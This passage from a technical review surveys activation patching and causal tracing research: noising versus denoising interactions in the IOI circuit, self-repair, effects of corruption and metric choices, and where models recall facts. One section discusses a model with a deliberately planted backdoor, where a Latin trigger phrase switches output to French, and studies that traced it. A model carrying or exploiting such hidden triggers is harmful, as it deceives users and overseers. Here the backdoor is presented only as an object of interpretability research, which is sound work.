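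Rank correlations give the many heads with almost no effect as much weight as the few that matter, so a low value doesn't prove that the leading heads change, although in IOI they do. The next table gives average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names, and each head's rank among the model's 144 heads. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
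|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | +0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

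Noising makes head 9.6 look harmful, although it is one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. Denoising makes the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads look useless. Their output signals that a name has occurred twice, but the rest of the model is running on the corrupted prompt, where no name occurs twice, and can't use that signal.

Tests on compiled models would not have revealed this problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers built with Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into model weights, because the true circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method may succeed on those programs without ever having to handle interactions.

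### Why the obvious remedies fail

Ranking heads by denoising alone is the simplest way to remove the interaction, but in IOI it leaves eight of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads out of the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit. Ranking by noising puts all nine in the top 26, but the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128.

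Another option is to choose prompts that are more alike. Swapping the two names makes noising and denoising nearly agree, but all four Induction Heads then drop out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranked second with unrelated names. These heads contributed almost entirely through the interaction, which shrinks when the prompts are similar. Replacing the activation with a mean doesn't help either. No prompt produces the mean, so there is no corrupted run for the other half of the comparison.

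A complete account would require patching components in groups. The effect of patching a group equals the sum of the individual noising effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more of its components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far too many larger subsets to test.

These group terms can be large. Replacing all 26 circuit heads with their corrupted activations lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact. When the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, so corrupting them too makes the drop smaller. In the greater-than task, ablating one early MLP layer lowered the metric by 0.37 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11.

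Group experiments also showed that a negative interaction does not reliably indicate that a backup head does the same job as the Name Movers and would matter more without them. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all the Name Movers, three of the four backups that resemble them gained hardly any importance. The exception was head 10.2, whose noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 even though its own interaction was only −0.07. They therefore recommend using the interaction as a warning sign and to choose which groups to test, but not as a substitute for testing them.

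### States that single-site patching never reaches

Researchers describing a circuit often assume that if patching head B changes the logit difference by 0.5, B will still contribute 0.5 after an earlier head, A, has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, showed that patching one site at a time generally can't test this assumption. A site is any place where the experimenter replaces an activation.

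Suppose each head outputs one number, a or b, and that B normally computes b = 2a. On the clean prompt a = 1 and b = 2. Consider two hypotheses about the readout:

- additive: y = a + b
- rival: y = a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a)

| Intervention | a | b | y, additive | y, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 0 and let B recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 1 and leave A clean | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
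| Set A to 0 and hold B at its clean value | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 and B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two hypotheses predict the same readout in the first three rows, and they would do so for any other value of a single patch. Patching A moves the model along the line b = 2a, where the factor (b − 2a) is zero, and patching B keeps a at 1, where the factor (a − 1) is zero. Single-site data therefore cannot separate the hypotheses, even though they predict different effects for B when A is at 0. Lowering b from 2 to 1 then reduces the readout by 1 under the additive hypothesis and has no effect under the rival.

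Kadu and colleagues count how many such rivals exist. If the readout is a polynomial in a and b of degree 3 or less, it has 10 free coefficients. On each of the two lines, the polynomial reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. The lines meet at the clean state, so together they give 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent constraints. That leaves 3 of the 10 dimensions, or 30%, undetermined. With five sites, a cubic has 56 coefficients and single-site patching gives 16 constraints, which leaves 71.4% of the dimensions undetermined.

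These percentages assume that each site's output is an affine function of the earlier ones. Single-site patching reveals more when the connections are curved, because patching A then moves the model along a curve. It misses only polynomials of degree 5 or higher when the connection is a normalisation step, and it misses no polynomials when the connection is a simple softmax. The results for curved connections cover only pairs of sites. All of these theorems describe idealised connections, with each site summarised by one number.

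In trained models, single-site patching gives weak evidence rather than none. Across 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, it could in principle distinguish every cubic hypothesis. But in 171 of the runs, the kind of term that separates the two hypotheses above was over ten times as detectable, in mean square, when both sites were patched together as when they were patched one at a time. These results measure how easily each experiment could detect such a term, not whether the models contain one. They come from a re-analysis of data the team had already inspected.

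### The four-point contrast

The last two rows of the table point to a direct test. Let Y(u, v) be the readout with A's output set to u and B's set to v, and let 0 stand for a head's own clean output. With A clean, the effect of B is Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0). With A changed to u, it is Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0). The four-point contrast is the second effect minus the first:

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

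A contrast of zero means that patching B has the same effect whether or not A is patched. In the example, the contrast is 1 − 2 − 2 + 3 = 0 under the additive hypothesis and 0 − 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 under the rival. Single-site patching gives only Y(0, v) and Y(0, 0), because patching A alone lets B recompute. The test therefore takes two extra runs for each combination of u and v.

Kadu and colleagues applied it to IOI in GPT-2 small, with the four S-Inhibition Heads as A and the three Name Movers as B. Of 36 runs on three prompts, 31 completed and varied enough in their output to analyse. Each of these covered 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, the contrast had a root mean square of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest contrast for a single combination in the median run was 17.4% of that effect.

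They then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight templates. In all eight, the contrast met both size criteria by staying below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range of the Name Mover's effects. These criteria were fairly lenient. The first limit is 14 times the earlier median, and the second is around 6.5% of a typical effect, because the range was about 6.5 times the typical effect.

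The planned comparison used early heads with no known role in IOI as controls. It was inconclusive because most of the control contrasts were too close to rounding error to measure reliably, so we don't yet know whether the IOI pairs interact more than arbitrary pairs do. The registered plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues still class the overall result as exploratory.

Even so, this result is evidence that interactions can be small in practice. It seems to conflict with the large interactions in the table of IOI heads, but part of the explanation is that those are between one head and the entire rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured pairs, and found an interaction of 0.63 logits between S-Inhibition Head 8.6 and Negative Name Mover 10.7. But when they patched only the S-Inhibition Head, they let the later head recompute, so their figure includes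 any change in that head's output. Kadu and colleagues held the later head's output fixed. The two results are compatible if earlier heads mainly change the outputs of later heads, and the outputs then combine almost additively. The two studies measured different pairs of heads, so this is an inference, and nobody has tested it directly.

Single-site data isn't a safe basis for predicting the contrast on other circuits, even if the contrast is small on one. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to their single-site measurements, its predictions of the contrast were off by 7.45 logits in the median run, while predicting zero was off by 0.010.

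### When every patch flips the answer and no ablation does

Patching and ablation can disagree even without any interaction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves this for an idealised model with four properties:

- Several components each add a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by a number that depends on the input.
- Deleting one component leaves the others, and the rest of the computation, unchanged.
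- The readout is a linear function of the residual stream.
- The sign of the readout determines the decision.

Suppose only two components contribute to the readout. On prompt A each contributes +1, so the readout is 2 and the decision is positive. On prompt B each contributes −0.5, so the readout is −1 and the decision is negative. Now intervene on one component while the model processes prompt B:

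- Patching in its value from prompt A gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the decision flips.
- Ablating it gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the decision stays the same.

The same holds for the other component, so patching either one alone flips the decision, but ablating either one alone does not. Patching changes the readout by the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts (1.5), while ablation changes it by the size of the component's contribution on the current prompt (0.5). By the theorem, neither quantity limits the other in general, and the construction works for two or more components.

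The result depends on the type of ablation. Here ablation deletes the component's contribution, which in this model is the same as zero ablation. Resample ablation with prompt A as the source would be identical to the patch and would flip the decision. The result also depends on the direction of patching. Patching one component from prompt B into the run on prompt A lowers the readout from 2 to 0.5, which is still positive.

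The paper tested for the effect in small transformers trained on a synthetic lookup task. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped the answer 85% of the time, but ablating the weights behind that output left 57% of answers correct. Patching and ablation therefore disagreed, though less cleanly than in the theorem.

The assumption most likely to fail is that other components stay unchanged. For example, ablating an attention head changes the input to the MLP layer that follows it. Across 39 ablations in five networks, the idealised model's predictions became less accurate as this effect grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A threshold that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations did not separate them in the other 25.

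### Self-repair

Later components often compensate for the ablation of an earlier one. Researchers call this self-repair, and they measure it by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct answer's logit with the total effect of ablating the head. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in IOI, when the Backup Name Movers made up for the ablated Name Movers. They suspected that dropout during training had caused it. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. They ablated every layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated attention layer explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

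Some of the self-repair in IOI comes from the Negative Name Movers, two heads that suppress a name the model is already about to predict. Ablating the Name Movers stops them from promoting "Mary", so the Negative Name Movers suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after Name Mover ablation to these two heads.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) used ordinary training text rather than selected tasks. They resample-ablated individual heads in several model families, using a million tokens for many of the models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

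They traced part of it to LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to that of the other components shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions are scaled up. For example, suppose the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation reduces the divisor by about 2%. Removing the head's contribution leaves 14.5, and the smaller divisor raises that to about 14.8. The logit therefore falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

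On average, this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication. The rescaling also depends on the replacement value, so some self-repair is a side effect of the ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, rescaling favoured repair on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

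Another part of the self-repair came from individual neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons accounted for much of this effect on any given token, but which neurons they were varied between tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They were less worried about circuit discovery, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and remain visible even if ablation understates their importance.

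### Counterweights and dormant backups

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a single explanation. In their view, later components counteract an earlier one all the time, in proportion to its signal, rather than switching on when it fails. On this account, ablation removes the signal and so reveals a counteracting effect that was already there.

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these accounts because it tests only one level of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues varied the level continuously in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. They fitted a straight line to each later component's response at three levels, then used it to predict the response at two levels in between. A component that switched on at some threshold would not follow a line. Of 81 later components (mostly single neurons or similar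 directions), 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the earlier signal. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new levels, depending on the model. In IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

The team chose the 81 components because their weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may not be typical. The intermediate levels also do not rule out every other smooth curve. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the team checked, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, but the models, tasks and measures all differed.

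If the counterweight account is right, self-repair can happen without an interaction. A neuron that always cancels 70% of a head's output leaves a net effect of 0.3 under both noising and denoising. So a counterweight that is equally strong on both prompts can't by itself explain the interaction of −2.28 for Name Mover 9.9.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on backup heads that are inactive in the intact model. On its IOI prompts, ablating the three Name Movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times the damage expected from the heads' individual effects.

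They also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can miss such a backup completely. In that model, a head that writes nothing unless the Name Movers fail can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect of zero as a head that never writes anything. Any score based on these measurements must therefore be the same for both heads.

To solve this, they ablate each candidate twice, once with the Name Movers intact and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In this ranking, a randomly chosen backup head placed above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on the amount of damage.

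The test somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups in a similar way, by ablating the Name Movers and looking for heads whose direct effect was then large. The method also needs a list of primary components to remove, so a researcher must already have found part of the circuit. Gong and colleagues tried it on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, for which no list of true backups exists. In all eight, adding the heads it selected made a circuit more complete than adding the same number of random heads.

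## Localisation experiments repeated with other corruptions and metrics

Zhang and Nanda reran known results for factual recall, IOI and three other tasks, changing one choice at a time. They compared Gaussian noise with token swaps, several metrics with one another, and patches to single layers with patches to several layers at once. In all of their experiments, they copied clean activations into a corrupted run, so they did not test copying corrupted activations into a clean run. The largest model they used has 6 billion parameters.

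### The peak in factual recall

To corrupt prompts by swapping tokens, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs from the factual prompts of Meng and colleagues, matching prompts that have the same number of tokens but different answers. In one pair, the prompts ask for the city of the Eiffel Tower (Paris) and of Kinkakuji Temple (Kyoto). Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. On these prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49%, and the logit difference between the two answers averaged 6.85.

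Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. With Gaussian noise, the effect peaked around layer 16, in line with the original finding. With token swaps, the peak was hardly noticeable, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. Noise also gave a more pronounced peak than swaps in GPT-2 large, a smaller model. The first three layers had large effects too, but Zhang and Nanda set these aside because the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly influences the output on any task.

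This weakens the case that facts are recalled specifically in the middle layers, since that claim rests on the peak. The gap may arise because the two corruptions remove different information. Noise hides that the subject is a landmark at all, while a swap replaces one landmark with another and keeps everything they have in common. Restoring the middle layers after noise could therefore bring back both the general category and the specific landmark. But this can be only part of the explanation, because the gap also appeared in the logit difference. The category should raise the logits of "Paris" and "Kyoto" about equally, so its effect should largely cancel there.

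The metric mattered more for the other half of the original claim, that recall happens at the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers at every token position and summed the effects over all layers. The table gives the total at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
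| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise was the corruption and logit difference the metric, patching the last subject token had less effect than patching the middle ones. When the metric was probability, the last token had more effect under both corruptions, and also in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. This is partly because probability exaggerates the larger of two effects when the starting probability is low. If one patch raises the logit difference from −3.5 to −2.5 and another raises it to −1.5, the second effect is twice as large in logit difference but 3.3 times as large in probability.

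Noise gave a clearer peak in the middle layers, but swaps concentrated more of the effect on the last subject token, so each corruption gave stronger support to a different half of the claim. The two results are compatible because the ratios include the early layers.

### Patching several layers at once

Zhang and Nanda also tested whether patching a window of layers together, as Meng and colleagues did with ten-layer windows, has a larger effect than the sum of patching each layer alone. They patched each layer separately and summed the effects over each window, so the total for layer 4, for instance, combined the effects of layers 2 to 6. They then compared the highest total in the middle layers with the highest effect of a joint patch.

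With the original corruption (noise) and metric (probability), the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. With other corruptions and metrics, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak. Single layers showed only a weak peak or none, whatever the corruption or metric.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the gap. A joint patch stops corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, and several layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. Using probability as the metric can also inflate a joint effect when the layers don't interact. Suppose five layers each add 0.5 to a logit difference of −3.5. Each patch alone raises the probability by 0.018, or 0.09 in total, but all five together raise it by 0.24. This can't explain the whole gap, because joint patching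 usually gave a higher peak with logit difference too.

A peak from a ten-layer window therefore reflects the combined effect of those layers and doesn't show that recall happens in the central one. In GPT-2 XL, such a window covers about a fifth of the model. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how vision-language models read values from bar charts, patches two or four layers together. It likewise interprets a larger effect as accumulated recovery, without assuming that every layer in the window does the same thing. Using a window doesn't always change the result. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-VL-4B with three-layer windows as with single layers.

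### Which heads each combination finds in IOI

For IOI, Zhang and Nanda patched each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small in turn and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first experiment corrupted only the second "John", by replacing it with "Mary" or adding noise to its embedding. The second experiment left that token unchanged and corrupted the two names before it, using random names or noise. The table lists the detected heads. A head is "helpful" if restoring its clean output moved the model towards the right answer, and "harmful" if restoring it moved the model away from that answer.

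| Corruption, metric | Second "John" corrupted: helpful | Harmful | First "John" and "Mary" corrupted: helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap, probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 | 9.9 | none |
| Swap, KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
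| Noise, logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Noise, KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the Name Movers, and 10.7 and 11.10 are the Negative Name Movers. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, 5.5 is an Induction Head, and 0.10 and 3.0 are Duplicate Token Heads.

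Every head in the table belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so no combination produced a false positive by that standard. But when only the second "John" was corrupted, each combination found just six to eight of the circuit's 26 heads and missed two of the three Name Movers. Zhang and Nanda concluded that the original discovery had needed both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

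Noise and swaps disagreed less when the metric was logit difference. Noise detected only one head that swaps did not, head 3.0, and in the second experiment both detected the same heads. With probability or KL divergence, noise missed heads 8.10 and 9.9 and labelled head 0.10 as harmful. These comparisons depend on a cut-off that moves with the spread of all 144 effects, so a head can go undetected without any change in its own effect.

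### Corrupting different tokens

The choice of which token to corrupt changed the results far more than the choice between noise and swaps. With logit difference as the metric, moving the corruption from the second "John" to the two earlier names removed every S-Inhibition, Induction and Duplicate Token Head from the list and added the two missing Name Movers.

The circuit explains why. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" leaves both names in the sentence and changes only which one is repeated, so patching traces the signal about the repetition, which passes through the S-Inhibition Heads. In the second experiment, the corrupted prompt might begin "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John", so it no longer contains "Mary". Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads can't bring "Mary" back, because they can only steer attention among names in the prompt. Restoring a Name Mover can, because its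 clean output already carries the name.

Neither list is wrong, but a researcher who tried only one of the two corruptions would describe half of the mechanism.

### Does noise break the mechanism?

Zhang and Nanda suspected that Gaussian noise does more than remove information, because the model never encountered such embeddings in training. Their first indication came from head 0.10, which, like the other Duplicate Token Heads, normally helps the model. Under noise, restoring its clean output appeared to make the model worse by all three metrics, although with logit difference the effect was too small to count as a detection. The head's usual attention pattern also largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda think noise affects early layers most, and head 0.10 is in the first layer, where it reads the noisy embedding directly.

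On clean prompts, the Name Mover heads assign an average attention weight of 0.58 to "Mary" from the end of the sentence. Under token swaps, the pattern is the same with the names reversed. Under noise, the heads divide their attention almost equally, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

Zhang and Nanda interpret the even split as a sign that noise disrupts the heads' mechanism. The split isn't conclusive evidence of this, because an intact head might also divide its attention equally if it had lost the information about which name was repeated.

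Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads helps to separate the two possibilities. These heads supply most of the information that the Name Movers use to choose between the names, so the patch should repair the Name Movers if missing information is the only problem. Under swaps, the patch raised the normalised logit difference to 1.04, slightly above full recovery, and the Name Movers' attention nearly returned to normal. Under noise, the normalised logit difference reached only 0.49 and their attention stayed abnormal. The noise must therefore interfere in some other way as well, and Zhang and Nanda speculate that further corrupted information reaches the Name Movers by other routes.

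They call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a single task in a small model. They also say they are not claiming that results obtained with noise are illusory or overly inflated.

### The harmful head that probability missed

Negative Name Mover 11.10 appears in five of the six lists for the second "John". It is missing only for swaps scored by probability, because probability cannot fall below zero and the model gave "Mary" an average of only 0.03 after the swap. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the cut-off for a harmful head at −0.027. A head therefore had to remove about nine-tenths of the remaining probability to count as harmful. Head 11.10 removed 0.022, or nearly three-quarters, so it did not reach the cut-off.

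Noise left the probability of "Mary" at 0.13, so harmful heads had more room to lower it, and both Negative Name Movers were detectable by probability. Zhang and Nanda also replaced all three names with unrelated ones, as Wang and colleagues had done, which reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. Neither head then stood out by probability, but both were still detectable by logit difference.

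KL divergence can also miss these heads, although it has no such floor. In the experiment that corrupted the first two names, it detected all three Name Movers but neither of the negative Name Movers.

### Years, docstrings and sums

Three other tasks show that no simple rule predicts which corruption or metric gives the clearer result.

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda replaced the 45 with 01 or added noise to it. When they replaced it and used logit difference as the metric, they detected heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, which earlier studies had found by more sophisticated methods, and one other head. With noise, they detected only two of those four, along with six other heads.

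Under noise, head 6.1 appeared harmful when measured by logit difference but helpful when measured by probability or KL divergence. The logit difference in this task is unusual because it adds up the logits of all later years and subtracts those of all earlier years. For 1745, the century has 54 later years and 45 earlier ones, so a head that raised the logit of every year by 1 would score 9. If there were only one right and one wrong answer, such a change would cancel out.

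In the docstring task, a four-layer transformer without MLP layers has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. All six combinations of corruption and metric detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last token, the two that an earlier study had found to copy the argument's name. With probability as the metric, these were the only detections under either corruption. With logit difference, noise corruption produced twelve more, four of them harmful. Logit difference therefore gave the least clean results here, while noise corruption with probability, which did badly elsewhere, gave clean ones.

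Noise's tendency to produce sharper peaks than token swaps reversed in arithmetic. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two solved problems followed by an unsolved one, and patched single MLP layers at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the effects were up to four times as concentrated under token swaps as under noise. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. Neither corruption therefore always gives the sharper peak, and sharpness alone can't show which one is right.

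Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, whose 2023 study supplied this task, had used a metric of their own:

½ · [ (P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)) / P_corrupted(r) + (P_corrupted(r′) − P_patched(r′)) / P_patched(r′) ]

Here r is the correct answer and r′ is the answer to the corrupted sum. With this metric and token swaps, Zhang and Nanda reproduced the original result and found an extremely pronounced peak. The first term usually dominated because it divides by the correct answer's probability after a swap, which is tiny, and this small denominator produced much of the peak. For example, a rise in that probability from 0.001 to 0.05 gives a first term of 49, while a slightly larger rise from 0.1 to 0.15 gives 0.5.

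### Noise and its alternatives in newer models

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, made a similar comparison in Gaperon-8B. During training, the model's developers had planted a backdoor that makes it switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the phrase by replacing its embeddings with either Gaussian noise or the embeddings of common English words, then restored the clean residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. They measured the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words.

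At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two corruptions gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other. At layer 3, the patch recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that the attention heads in the next few layers still have to read the Latin phrase at its own positions. Noise leaves nothing usable at those positions, whereas ordinary words provide a coherent context in which the restored signal can survive.

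The main structure of the circuit was the same in both cases, with early heads assembling the signal and the last MLP layer turning it into French. But under noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar meaningless text instead of English in six of ten test cases.

Noise produced a smaller gap between the clean and corrupted runs than ordinary words did, although the team had worried that such a broken baseline would exaggerate the gap. The median value of the metric was about 5.5 in the clean run, −0.9 under noise and −2.4 with ordinary words. Results also varied much more under noise.

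For images, *Where To Look?* (2026) traced several vision-language models under two corruptions, blur and the noising process used in diffusion models, and measured the correlation between causal importance and spatial alignment. In Qwen-2.5 the correlation was 0.09 under diffusion noise and 0.03 under blur. In LLaVA-NeXT it changed sign, from 0.04 under diffusion noise to −0.02 under blur. All of these values are close to zero, so the conclusion that the relationship is weak held under both corruptions.

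Researchers have not settled on one corruption since 2023. *Explaining the Explainer* cites Zhang and Nanda as a reason to avoid noise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how language models evaluate sources, still applies noise at three standard deviations to models with 64 layers and averages over ten draws. In some conditions the noise barely changed the output, which made the denominator of the normalised effect almost zero. The study therefore caps extreme values.

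### Later evidence on where models recall facts

The average pattern that Meng and colleagues reported has reappeared in newer models, mostly in studies that kept their experimental choices. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, corrupted the input with Gaussian noise, measured probability and restored ten-layer windows in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order rather than left to right. In all four models, restoring early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token had a strong effect. Restoring a single layer again had little effect, and a ten-layer window covers about a third of each model, so these results locate the effect only approximately.

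Park and Jo also ran two checks without noise in the diffusion models. They estimated the importance of each MLP layer from gradients on the clean prompt, and in a separate test they replaced ten-layer windows of MLP outputs with zeros. The rankings of layer windows from both methods correlated with those from causal tracing at 0.90 or above. This is the best evidence so far that noise did not create the pattern, but it is limited to the two diffusion models. Also, none of the three methods used token swaps, under which the peak had nearly vanished in GPT-2 XL.

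Results for Qwen models are less clear. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers at the last subject token had the largest effects. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models derived from them, early attention layers also had large effects, in some cases larger than those of the MLP layers. Park and Jo also found an early contribution from attention in Qwen2.5-7B, but it was secondary to that of the MLP layers.

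Choe and colleagues got conflicting results on how much attention layers matter. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring the subject's activations had 8% less effect when they held selected attention layers at their corrupted values, and 84% less when they did the same to MLP layers. But when they set attention outputs to zero across five early layers, the model produced far fewer plausible answers.

They regard the first of these tests as unreliable for attention, because information can take another route around a blocked layer. An OR gate would produce the same pattern. The tests also used different replacement values and metrics, so they can't show which difference caused the conflict.

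Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer contains many separate "experts" and a router sends each token to a few of them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the output of layer 44 at the final token raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average, and a single expert accounted for about half of this. In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 raised it by 0.46, but the expert they had selected contributed only 0.10, less than the other active experts in that layer.

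A successful patch of a whole layer therefore doesn't show that one part of the layer is responsible. Lu and colleagues patched only the final token, so their results don't apply to the last subject token. They do show why the choice of metric matters. The patch to the Qwen expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction, so accuracy would have shown no effect.

These patterns are all averages, and individual facts often differ from them. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced a few facts in GPT-2 XL under different wordings. The location of the Eiffel Tower traced to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the sentence, and that of the Space Needle to layer 18 or 14. These five prompts come from a demonstration of a software tool, so they prove little by themselves. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a similar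 spread over 652 facts in GPT-J, many of which traced to layers outside the range that editing methods usually target.

Hase and colleagues also questioned Meng and colleagues' use of editing results as evidence for where facts are stored. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

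The average success score was 99% at layer 6, which leaves little variation there to explain. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other editing methods and measures of success. Editing also scored above 96% in every layer they tested except the last, so a successful edit in a middle layer is poor evidence that the fact is stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reached the same conclusion about truthfulness. Its optimised edit to 16 attention heads worked about as well as retraining the whole model, even though the claim that truthfulness is located in those heads fails in that case.

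Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where information is present during a run, but they object to using it to decide where to edit. Park and Jo found that tracing in diffusion models predicted the best layers to edit almost perfectly in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98) but poorly in Dream (0.33), so they chose the layers by testing edits directly. *Moir* (2026), a more recent editing method, still uses causal tracing to choose layers.

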